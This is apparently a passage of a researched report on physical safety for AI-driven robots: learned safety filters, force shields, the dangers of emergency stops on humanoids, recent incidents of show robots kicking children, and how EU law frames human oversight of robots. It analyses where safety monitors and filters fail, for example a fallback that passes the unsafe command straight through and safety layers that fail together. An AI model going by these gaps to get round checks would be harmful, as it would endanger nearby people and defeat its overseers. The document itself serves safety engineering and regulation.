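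A single check took about 43 ms, almost all of it to process the images and words, which fits within the 50 ms between commands. But the results in the table come from a slower version that generates 100 or 200 alternative movements and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. That took about 220 ms and worked only because the simulator waited for it. The fast version, which uses the movement from its safety network directly, had slightly fewer collisions in the first two tasks but completed the three-block stack in only 33% of runs.

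The training also depended on the simulator, which measured the exact distance to each forbidden object. A limit such as "don't spill anything" is hard to measure as a distance, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise failures in images. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of them, and several models classified all or nearly all of the images as safe. A filter that relied on Gemini's judgements would have missed almost half of the failures, though newer models may do better.

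People can label the failures instead. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a filter on images labelled as showing a spill or no spill. A real arm then had to lift an open bag of small sweets. It made 20 attempts from each of three starting positions with each method:

| Method | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
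| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a safety policy when a spill seems likely | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Choosing the closest acceptable movement | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The last two methods were equally safe, but making the smallest possible change to each command let the robot finish the task twice as often. The filter compared 7,600 possible movements in about 10 ms, which was easily fast enough to keep up.

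### Limiting force instead of distance

A robot cannot avoid touching the socket when it pushes in a plug. In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), a vision-language-action model proposes how soft or stiff the arm should be during contact, but does not command the motors directly. Software called a shield checks each proposal 250 times a second.

The danger is that stiffening the arm while it is pressing against something adds energy, as if someone had swapped a compressed spring for a stronger one. If the arm is a distance x from its target position and its stiffness rises by ΔK, the added energy is

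½ · ΔK · x²

Raising the stiffness from 500 to 2,000 N/m when x is 10 mm adds 0.075 J of energy. The shield tracks how much energy is available for such changes. Damping increases this amount, and raising the stiffness or virtual mass reduces it. If too little energy is available, the shield applies only part of the change. A separate monitor slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stops it at 25 N.

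In the earlier example of a hand pressing into a stiff surface at 50 mm/s, the force would rise by 4 N between two of the shield's checks, compared with 230 N during a person's reaction time.

This method inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials on a real arm, while two comparison controllers succeeded in 18 and 11. No trial crossed either force threshold. With a larger plug for charging electric cars, the method succeeded in 17 of 30 trials.

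The proof in Cao and colleagues covers the exchange of energy but not the peak force. In 192 simulated insertions, the shield never broke its energy rule, but about 5% of trials exceeded the force or torque limits. A reader who saw only "zero violations" could wrongly conclude that the contact was always gentle.

### Proofs and trials

A proof about a control barrier function applies to a model of the robot and its surroundings. Agarwal and Raghunathan list the standard proof's assumptions: a hazard that does not move, exactly known positions and shapes, a safe starting position, continuous control, and always having a safe command that the arm can carry out. The working system departs from these assumptions, so they present the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

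The proof is still useful because engineers can test each of its assumptions by measurement. At the panel, the arm's lag used less than 1 mm of the 50 mm margin, which left about 49 mm for errors in the map. If engineers find that the camera can be wrong by 60 mm, they know before anyone gets hurt that the margin is too small.

A learned filter offers no such list. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned parts rule out a formal guarantee, and Tabbara and colleagues do not claim one for their filter. The evidence has to come from trials, and detecting rare failures takes many of them. From one of the three starting positions with the bag, the robot never spilled anything without a filter, so only the 40 filtered trials from the other two positions tested the filter. A filter that failed in 5% of such trials would still have a 13% chance of completing all 40 without a failure. Training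 details also matter. In a related test, an otherwise similar filter that had not learned from the ordinary policy's movements let the robot spill the sweets in 20% of trials.

But learned filters can handle hazards that nobody knows how to express as a distance or a force. It probably makes sense to use both, relying on measured limits on speed, force and distance to justify letting anyone near the robot, and on a learned filter to prevent spills and similar damage.

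The choice of fallback can matter more than the proof. The table shows what each system does when it has no acceptable command.

| Filter | Time per check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5.5–5.7 ms on average | The arm holds still |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | About 2 ms | The policy's original command goes to the robot |
| Cao and colleagues | Every 4 ms | The arm becomes softer and the task pauses |
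| Nakamura and colleagues | About 10 ms | A learned safety policy takes over |
| Tabbara and colleagues | 43 ms, or about 220 ms with alternatives | A learned safety network chooses the movement |

Agarwal and Raghunathan's fallback removes the protection when the filter cannot find a safe way past the hazard, which is when protection matters most. Holding still would be safer beside a stationary glass, but not if a person's hand is moving towards the arm.

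### Whether a filter closes the speed gap

A safety filter can make up for slow human reactions when the hazard is on the map. A tool moving at 200 mm/s travels 46 mm, nearly the whole margin at the panel, in the 230 ms before a supervisor would start to press a stop button. The filter stopped the tool at the boundary even though the operator was deliberately steering it towards the wrong switch.

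But the filter protects only against hazards that someone has named and the sensors have located. The panel map contained one switch and two areas of wall. If a colleague had put a hand between the tool and the target, the filter would not have stopped the tool from hitting the hand. A laser scanner around a factory robot, by contrast, reacts to anything that enters its field, whether or not anyone expected it.

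The panel filter checks only the tool, so the robot's elbow or other hand could still strike the neighbouring switch. It also does not check the automatic return, during which the joints can turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. At that rate, a point half a metre from the shoulder moves at 75 cm/s, three times the limit for teaching an industrial robot by hand.

The operator's choice of target matters most. If the operator selects the wrong switch, the software removes the protection from that switch and guards the correct one, so the operator could cut power to the wrong circuit even with the filter working as designed. Utility procedures address this risk by having the worker carry the written sequence, read the nameplate on the device and check the step again before touching anything. A remote operator can do the same through the robot's camera, without needing quick reactions.

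The operator also has to notice when the filter is intervening. A display in the headset shows the selected target, the nearest forbidden object and whether the filter is changing commands or holding the arm. During the 61-second hold, the operator could see from this display that the arm was waiting, but still had to decide to bring it back. The robot could wait because a separate balance policy kept it standing.

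## Humanoid robots that cannot simply be switched off

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1, the model Liu and colleagues used at the electrical panel.

Children and adults were standing around the robot. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes a video in which the robot throws a few punches, turns in a circle and raises its leg into the boy. It then takes a few steps back, stands still for a few seconds and backs away again. The boy doubled over but was not seriously injured.

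林's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地* quotes the boy's parent as saying that the park's manager was operating the robot and that the staff did not react afterwards. Nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. The manager may have commanded it at that moment or started a routine that included it. The reports mention no attempt to stop the robot. 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) reports that Chinese state media said the park paused the show, but that the park later posted a video of the robot with an apology taped to its chest and advertised performances all day.

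### Whether a stop would have helped

The G1 has an emergency stop, and the *G1 User Manual* from the distributor MYBOTSHOP tells users to learn it before they switch the robot on, but using it in time is harder. To trigger the emergency stop on the R1, another Unitree humanoid, the operator has to hold two buttons for more than five seconds (MYBOTSHOP, *R1 User Manual*), which is much longer than a kick takes.

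A single button that worked instantly might not have protected the boy either. If the turn and the kick together took one second, an operator as fast as the average person in Sugimoto's experiment would have let go of the button after 0.53 s, when the robot was already turning or standing on one leg. The operator needed to stop the robot earlier, when children came within reach of its legs, and to do that had to watch the crowd more than the robot.

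Other shows have gone wrong in similar ways. In November 2025, a remotely controlled robot at a science museum in Xiangyang stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, knocking out four of her teeth. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, a museum official said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance". In March 2026, a robot performing inside a cordon in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm. It continued its routine while its handlers tried to restrain it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic*. In May, a robot at a school sports day tripped and kept kicking after it fell, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. The last two robots behaved as if they were playing back a stored sequence open-loop.

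The World of Chinese cites an estimate that most of the more than 10,000 humanoids that Unitree and AgiBot sold in 2025 went into entertainment. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the magazine China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), quotes a manager at another amusement park that owns several robots. His park assigns an operator and a safety attendant to each show, bans large, fast movements when the robot interacts with children and clears the crowd before any big move. He said that no common standard requires such measures and that they depend on each operator's conscience. The magazine adds that at many venues, a quick emergency stop depends on the experience of the staff.

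### Why a humanoid falls

An emergency stop can also create a hazard if it cuts power to a humanoid. Some of these robots weigh almost 90 kg, and if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva said in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026.

A standing robot behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ankle. Let L be the height of the robot's centre of mass and θ a small angle by which it leans. Gravity makes the lean accelerate in proportion to itself:

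acceleration of θ = (g/L) · θ

If the robot starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after a time t is

θ(t) = θ₀ · ½ · (e^(t/τ) + e^(−t/τ)), with τ = √(L/g)

For a centre of mass 0.9 m high, the time constant τ is √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 s. Once the fall is under way, the lean grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.3 s. A lean of 1 degree becomes 1.3 degrees after 0.23 s, 2.7 degrees after half a second and nearly 14 degrees after one second. The robot hits the floor after about 1.6 s.

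The robot loses the chance to save itself much earlier. It can resist a forward lean by pressing down with its toes, but the floor cannot push back on it from beyond the toes. If x is how far the centre of mass is ahead of the ankle and v is its forward speed, the robot can recover without taking a step only if

x + τ · v < distance from ankle to toe

A lean of 1 degree puts the centre of mass 1.6 cm ahead of the ankle. Without correction, this distance grows as 1.6 cm · e^(t/τ), where τ is about 0.31 s, and passes 10 cm, a plausible distance to the toe, after 0.56 s. In that time, a controller running at 1 kHz can issue about 560 corrections, while a person with a remote control could perhaps make one.

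An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m has

80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 700 J

of energy to lose in a fall, about 16 times the energy of Ace's racket at full speed. Anyone underneath would absorb part of it.

How the robot falls depends on what the stop does to its joints. The manual from UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoids, describes two stops. A button on the remote control stiffens all the joints. If that does not work in time, the user should press a button on the robot's back, which cuts the power. Stiff legs can keep a robot standing if its weight is over its feet, but a robot stopped in the middle of a kick would topple with its joints locked. When the power is cut, the legs go limp and fold under the robot. Someone also has to reach behind a robot that is already out of control to press the button on its back.

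Some robots use damping instead, in which the joints resist movement but accept no commands. Rainbow Robotics uses damping on a four-legged robot and warns that the robot may sink to the ground. This is gentler than a humanoid's fall because four legs make a wide base. Losing power is rougher than damping. Unitree Robotics' *B1 User Manual* (2022) warns that its four-legged robot drops flat if it shuts down while standing. Walking robots also need room to stop. Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow about 1 m on flat ground and more on slopes, compared with the 0.15 m of braking assumed for the factory arm in the separation example.

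### Three kinds of stop

Safety engineers sort stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop first brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. On a fixed arm with working brakes, all three usually end with the arm holding still. On a humanoid, they can end very differently:

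| What the robot is doing | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing with empty hands | It falls, perhaps onto someone | It kneels or sits down, then loses power | It stays standing for as long as its controller and battery last |
| Carrying a 20 kg box | The robot and the box both fall | It puts the box down and kneels, if there is room | It stands and holds the box while the battery drains |
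| Steadying a ladder with a person on it | It may let go or fall against the ladder | It leaves the ladder unsupported unless the person climbs down first | It keeps the ladder steady |

The box adds weight and also makes balancing harder. If an 80 kg robot holds a 20 kg box 40 cm in front of its ankles, it has to keep its own centre of mass 10 cm behind them to stay balanced. If its hands suddenly let go, the robot is leaning too far back and has to step or shift forward at once. Relaxing only the hands is therefore not a safe way to release a load.

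Category 2 looks best in much of the table, but only if the robot's controller is working. If the controller is faulty, leaving the power on lets it keep driving the motors. An operator would have to judge both the fault and the situation to choose the right stop, and half a second is not enough time for that. Designers therefore have to choose the response in advance or change the robot so that fewer stops are dangerous.

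### Cages and wheels

The simplest remedy is to keep people out of the area where the robot might fall. Agility Robotics, an American company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, according to Mint. If one loses power, it may damage itself and its load when it falls, but it should not hit a worker. The cage doesn't depend on software recognising people, but it rules out most of the jobs people want humanoids to do, such as carrying things through a busy warehouse or helping in a home.

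Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate, in California, puts long arms on a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics. A rigid object tips over once its centre of mass passes the edge of its base. If the base extends 30 cm from the centre and the centre of mass is 40 cm high, the robot tips over at a tilt of 37 degrees. A stiff humanoid with its toes 10 cm ahead of the ankle and its centre of mass at 90 cm tips over at 6 degrees.

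Dexmate's co-founder Yuzhe Qin said that the company's wheeled robot "will not fall." Its geometry supports that claim on a level floor, but the claim is too strong for a robot that may have to hold a heavy box at arm's length on a ramp. A wheeled robot can also brake and then cut its power without needing to balance. However, wheels are a disadvantage on stairs and rough ground, where legs are most useful.

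### Kneeling and collapsing on purpose

In September 2026, Agility announced Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work outside a cage. It watches for people with cameras and other vision sensors, and it can steer around them, stop, or lower itself to sit or kneel. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

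Kneeling gives the robot a larger base and a lower centre of mass, so it could probably rest there without power. But kneeling takes time, and if it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m. Someone who came round a corner 2 m away would reach the robot before it finished kneeling, so standing still might be safer in that case. A promotional video shows that the robot can kneel, but not how often it misses a person, how it copes with a crowd or whether it can kneel with a failed motor.

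Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed its 80 kg humanoid to handle some of those failures. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if, for example, a knee stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance, and if it cannot, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". This should endanger a smaller area than toppling stiffly, which can hit someone a full body length away. It would not protect a child standing at the robot's feet, and the robot has as much energy to lose as in any other fall. The remaining joints also have to work well enough to fold in the right order. Reger was describing a design, and only tests could show where the robot lands when a joint fails in mid-stride.

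### A second computer to watch the first

Nvidia, whose chips many robot companies use, is developing a safety system that runs alongside the software that does the robot's work. It combines a computer on the robot with sensors in the space around it. If one layer makes an error in assessing the situation, another is supposed to override it, according to Business Report, summarising Bloomberg. Digit 5 already uses an Nvidia chip to detect people, so part of the system is already a product, but this does not show how many accidents it prevents.

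The benefit of a second safety layer depends on how often both layers fail for the same reason. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss one in a million. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a dirty camera that both use, both miss about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

Amit Goel, who runs part of Nvidia's robotics business, said that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". This is reasonable if the safety system needs data on whether the robot is carrying a load to select how to stop it. But each connection can also carry an error from the functional software into the safety software meant to catch it.

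### Whether learned perception may decide when to stop

Conventional safety systems are deliberately simple. A laser scanner detects that something has entered its field without identifying it, so it cannot mistake a person for an object. Engineers can list its parts, estimate how often each one fails and add a second channel where a single failure would be dangerous. The Wall Street Journal report calls traditional industrial robots, which follow fixed rules, "deterministic", and humanoids that use AI for many jobs "probabilistic".

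Certifying a learned detector by testing it takes far longer than most companies can wait. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3/n per hour

To show that a detector fails less than once in a million hours, a company would need three million hours without a failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to collect those hours, and retraining the detector would put the old evidence in doubt. Models named the wrong hazard in about 1% of Agarwal and Raghunathan's moving-hazard runs, which suggests that current models are a long way from that reliability.

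The case for learned perception is that a simple sensor provides too little information for a robot to choose a safe response. In a busy corridor, a robot that stopped for every nearby object would hardly move. Samuel Reeves, whose company Fort Robotics makes safety controllers, said a humanoid needs to recognise people and determine their location and pose reliably enough to base safety decisions on the results. A robot that has detected only "something within 1 m" cannot tell whether kneeling would put its knees into a wheelchair.

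A common compromise is to let the learned system make the robot more cautious but never less. The learned system may slow the robot or make it kneel early, while a simple sensor with a fixed limit stops the robot whatever the learned system outputs. This works well on a fixed arm, because the sensor can cut the power and apply the brakes. On a two-legged robot, the sensor can still detect a person, but the response has to pass through the balance controller, which is complicated software even if it contains nothing learned. A humanoid therefore needs both a certified sensor and evidence that the robot can get safely to the ground from any posture it might be in when the sensor triggers.

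For the next few years, it seems sensible to keep heavy two-legged robots behind barriers and to use wheeled robots where people share the floor. Engineers can then use a stop that doesn't depend on the robot keeping its balance. Companies can also collect the operating hours they need to make a case for learned perception while putting fewer people at risk.

### A standard expected in 2028

Mint reports that an ISO expert panel is working on what happens when a humanoid loses its stability, and that the panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Existing standards were developed around fixed arms that stay in place when they stop. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that safety standards lag behind the technology, and that researchers wrote much less about standards than about physical safety.

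Companies are already selling these robots, so many will be in use before the standard appears. Rules about balance would also not remove all of the danger. The robot in Urumqi kept its balance, and the boy needed a fence or more distance from it. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 proposed safety assessments before a robot enters a shopping centre or school, common training for operators and compulsory accident reports. All of these could be introduced before engineers solve the problem of falling. Legislators in Hong Kong discussed possible rules for robots two days after the Urumqi incident, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

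### Leaving a task when permission ends

People sometimes want a robot to stop although nothing is wrong with it and nobody is in danger. A nurse may notice that a robot is carrying a meal to the wrong patient, or a manager may end a job early. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that designers of industrial robots should treat such a withdrawal of permission separately from a fault or a hazard. But stopping a physical action halfway can create a danger, so designers should decide in advance how the robot leaves each task and have someone approve that exit.

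For the robot with the meal, the approved exits might be:

- while its hand is moving towards the tray, draw the hand back and stand still
- while it is carrying the tray, put it down on the nearest clear table
- while the patient is taking the tray, hold on until the patient has its full weight or has let go

Gill-Lakhowal says factories may already have some exits in PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for making products in batches. Engineers should check whether those exits cover what a more autonomous robot does.

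Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Random tests can easily miss the most important moments. If handing over the tray takes half a second of a one-minute task, a random withdrawal has a 1 in 120 chance of falling within the handover. The team would need about 360 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, so it makes sense to test the handover deliberately as well.

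Companies should also record how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the motors, who approved the exit and what the robot was permitted to do at each stage. The robot continues its old task until the withdrawal arrives, and an exit such as putting down a tray then takes several more seconds. The supervisor needs to know beforehand which movements to expect. Otherwise, they may mistake a correct exit for disobedience and press the emergency stop, which could make the robot fall with the tray in its hands.

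## What European law requires of human oversight of robots

The European Union is due to have new oversight requirements for some robots that use AI by August 2028, about when ISO's experts expect to publish their standard for humanoids. Article 14 of the AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines, including industrial robots. An amendment in force since July 2026 changed how the two laws interact.

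### Who has to do what under Article 14

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider also has to identify the oversight measures before selling the system. It can build them in where technically feasible, leave them to the deployer, or do both.

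The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
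- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Parts of this list suit advisory software better than they suit robots. A bank employee can reverse a recommendation to refuse a loan, but if a robot makes a cut or breaks a glass, nobody can undo it. The requirement that the system halt in a safe state does suit robots. A button that cuts the power to a standing humanoid would stop it, but not in a safe state, because it could fall.

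Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority matters because a supervisor whose manager punishes every needless stop will tolerate more danger before stopping the robot, as the model by Helander and colleagues predicts.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of that part of the Act, gives the test for AI in products. Both of these conditions have to hold:

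1. The AI system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product.
2. The product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the law before it goes on sale.

For machines, the answer usually depends on the second condition. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that must undergo the independent check. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such safety systems built in. Being fast, heavy or moved by a learned policy is not enough to put a robot arm on the list.

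The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only software that goes on learning after the sale, or any software whose behaviour comes from training. If a manufacturer trains a camera system to recognise people and stops its learning before the sale, the system would need the independent check only under the broader reading, although it can overlook a person whichever reading applies. The regulation's references to an "intended evolution" of behaviour and to a machine's "learning phase" support the narrower reading but do not settle the question.

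### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Without this amendment, makers of high-risk AI for machinery would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B. These include the high-risk test and new rules on trials in real-world conditions, but not Articles 14 and 26. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary by a French organisation for workplace safety, describes the practical effect as excluding the AI Act's technical obligations.

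The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It does this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers that the Parliament and Council have given it. Either of them can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period.

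| Requirements | Start date before the amendment | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, through the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

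Unless the Commission acts early, manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before any version of Article 14 applies to them.

The duties of deployers may be missing for longer, because Article 26, which contains them, is not among the articles that the amending regulation requires the Commission to carry over. The requirements in question concern how manufacturers design and build machines, so a duty on factories to appoint a competent supervisor would fit poorly among them. National governments can still make rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as the rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

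Surgical robots are treated differently because the law on medical devices remains in Section A. If a surgical robot's AI is high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it directly from August 2028. The Commission may limit Article 14 where medical-device law already protects people equally well, but it has no such power over Article 26.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires without Article 14

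The Machinery Regulation contains many rules relevant to human oversight, most of which concern what the manufacturer has to build. The manufacturer must first remove hazards through design or, if that is impossible, minimise the risks. It must then add protective measures against the remaining risks. It may rely on warnings, training and protective equipment only after taking both steps.

An emergency stop must be a backup to other protection and cannot replace it. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

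The manufacturer must also avoid making anyone do monitoring that "requires lengthy concentration". Bainbridge put the limit on effective watching at half an hour, so a manufacturer would struggle to defend a design that relied on a worker to watch a robot for a whole shift.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, the control system has further requirements:

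- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the manufacturer to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn a better grip, but not to raise its own force limit to a dangerous level. Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. The named steps in SRT-H would be one way to do this, although they don't describe most of the robot's movement.

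Separate rules cover autonomous mobile machinery, which works and travels without an operator's permanent involvement. A warehouse robot on wheels could be an example. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link that gives a supervisor information and alerts them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisor may order the machine only to start, stop or move to a safe position and state, and only while they can see where it is moving and working, directly or through a camera.

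The machine may not operate when the supervisory function is off. The regulation defines this function as "non permanent surveillance", so apparently the link has to stay active but the supervisor can look away between alerts. Safety does not depend on the supervisor's reactions, because the machine has to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when someone is sending it orders. It also has to work inside a protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

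These limits allow a supervisor to do less than the remote workers in parcel sorting do. Someone who told a mobile robot where to grip a parcel would be doing more than ordering it to start, stop or move to safety. The manufacturer would probably have to treat that person as an operator and provide a separate control for the task.

The regulation's exclusions include robots specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories and equipment made specifically for amusement parks. A general-purpose humanoid like the one in Urumqi would probably not qualify for the amusement park exclusion just because someone used it in a park.

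### A robot that packs glasses

An invented example shows what these duties could mean in a factory. A two-armed robot at a fixed bench packs 300 g drinking glasses into cartons. One arm holds the cardboard divider open while the other puts in the glass. A learned policy issues 50 commands a second. A laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes close, and conventional software limits its speed and force. The robot packs a glass every six seconds, or 4,800 in an eight-hour shift, while a supervisor works nearby.

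This robot is probably not high-risk. Under the amended definition, the packing policy could count as a safety component even though it isn't meant to protect people, because the robot could throw a glass at someone if the policy failed. But the systems that do protect people, the scanner and the limits, contain no machine learning, so the robot falls outside the six categories and does not meet the second condition.

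The answer changes if the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera system that learns to recognise people and keeps learning in the factory. That system needs an independent check and becomes high-risk. The Machinery Regulation confines the check to the learned safety system, so the packing policy would probably still not be checked. This is sensible as long as the limits hold whatever the policy commands, but it is a weakness if the policy can cause an injury that no limit covers.

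The table shows how each duty would apply if the authorities nonetheless treated the whole robot as high-risk and the Commission's new requirements followed Article 14 closely. It also applies the rule on the robot's task and movement space.

| Duty | What a supervisor could do | What only built-in measures could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and detect faults | Learn which glasses the manufacturer tested, and notice when more of them break | Detect a slipping glass and tighten the grip |
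| Resist over-reliance | Open a sample of finished cartons, including some with deliberate faults | Protect people while the supervisor's attention lapses |
| Interpret output | Read the current step and the reason for an alarm on a display | Check 50 commands a second |
| Override or reverse | Reject a carton or cancel a job with the wrong glasses | Change a dangerous command before it reaches the motors |
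| Halt in a safe state | Stop the robot when it keeps breaking glasses | Keep hold of a glass when the power fails |
| Stay within the task and movement space | Check that the space suits the job | Keep both arms inside it |

The supervisor is most useful for problems that develop over minutes or hours. Suppose the robot normally breaks one glass in 1,000, or about five per shift. A batch of thinner glasses might raise this to one in 100, or six an hour. A supervisor who checks the number of broken glasses once an hour can notice the change and stop the job.

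A single slip happens too fast for the supervisor to react to. A glass that slips from the gripper 20 cm above the bench lands after 0.20 s, before a person would begin to move.

The gripper's force is easier to limit in advance. The glass weighs about 2.9 N. If two fingers press on it from opposite sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the force F of each finger has to satisfy

2 · 0.5 · F ≥ 2.9 N

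The fingers therefore need at least 2.9 N each, or about 6 N with a factor of two for acceleration. The manufacturer could cap the force at 10 N and use a spring to maintain the grip without power. This would help meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement that a machine must not drop what it is holding, even when the power fails. The cap is well below the average pain thresholds in the study of 40 men, so a person's trapped finger would be unlikely to be seriously harmed.

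The same limit is inadequate if a glass breaks, because the sharp edge, like the tip of a screwdriver, concentrates the force on a small area. The manufacturer has to keep hands away from the glass or make the robot detect the break and stop. The supervisor can then decide how to clear the bench.

### Whether a person must be able to intervene every time

On a strict reading, oversight requires someone who can intervene in each dangerous event. Article 14 gives this reading some support, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use and override it "in any particular situation". The Machinery Regulation's requirement that correction be possible "at all times" also supports it. Under this reading, the glass-packing robot fails the requirement because its supervisor can never stop a slip.

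Whether a robot fails the oversight requirement in practice also depends on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, discusses methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on the effectiveness of oversight. A checklist might record only that the robot has a stop button and a trained supervisor. An experiment could stage failures and measure how many the supervisor stops in time, which would test whether the robot can be "effectively" overseen. It would also show that the same supervisor can intervene in time over a wrong carton but not over a slip.

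Human oversight can also be read more broadly, as control over a robot's purpose, its limits and whether it runs at all. Article 14 of the AI Act supports this reading because it requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and allows the provider to build all of them in. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The Machinery Regulation's rules on emergency stops and mobile machinery also rely on the machine to protect people without waiting for a supervisor. Sheridan's supervisory control divides the work between person and machine in the same way, although he was writing about engineering, not these laws.

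The broader reading fits robots better. Approving every grip, at three seconds each, would take the supervisor four hours of every shift. This would require the lengthy concentration that manufacturers have to avoid, and a glass could still slip after the approval.

Even on the broader reading, a force limit alone should not count as human oversight. The same recital calls for a system that responds to its human operator, and for overseers with competence, training and authority. The abilities listed in Article 14 belong to people, so a scanner cannot satisfy the article by itself. In the glass factory, someone still needs the power to refuse a job, the knowledge to recognise when a limit no longer suits the work, and a stop that works.

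### Blame when nobody could have acted

Critics worry that oversight duties can make a person responsible for an accident they had no real chance to prevent. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions.

Suppose the robot drops a glass and a splinter injures a visitor. The supervisor's instructions are to watch the robot and stop it if there is danger, but a video shows the supervisor looking at a carton. An investigator might conclude that the supervisor neglected their duty, even though watching the robot would have made no difference. If the company can blame the supervisor, it has less reason to pay for a better gripper.

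Greater reliability could make this worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise because people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures. This fits the lapse in attention that Lin and colleagues saw in people supervising a reliable robot. The post's claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems is too strong, at least for the present text, which names automation bias. But the text requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not keep them attentive for eight hours.

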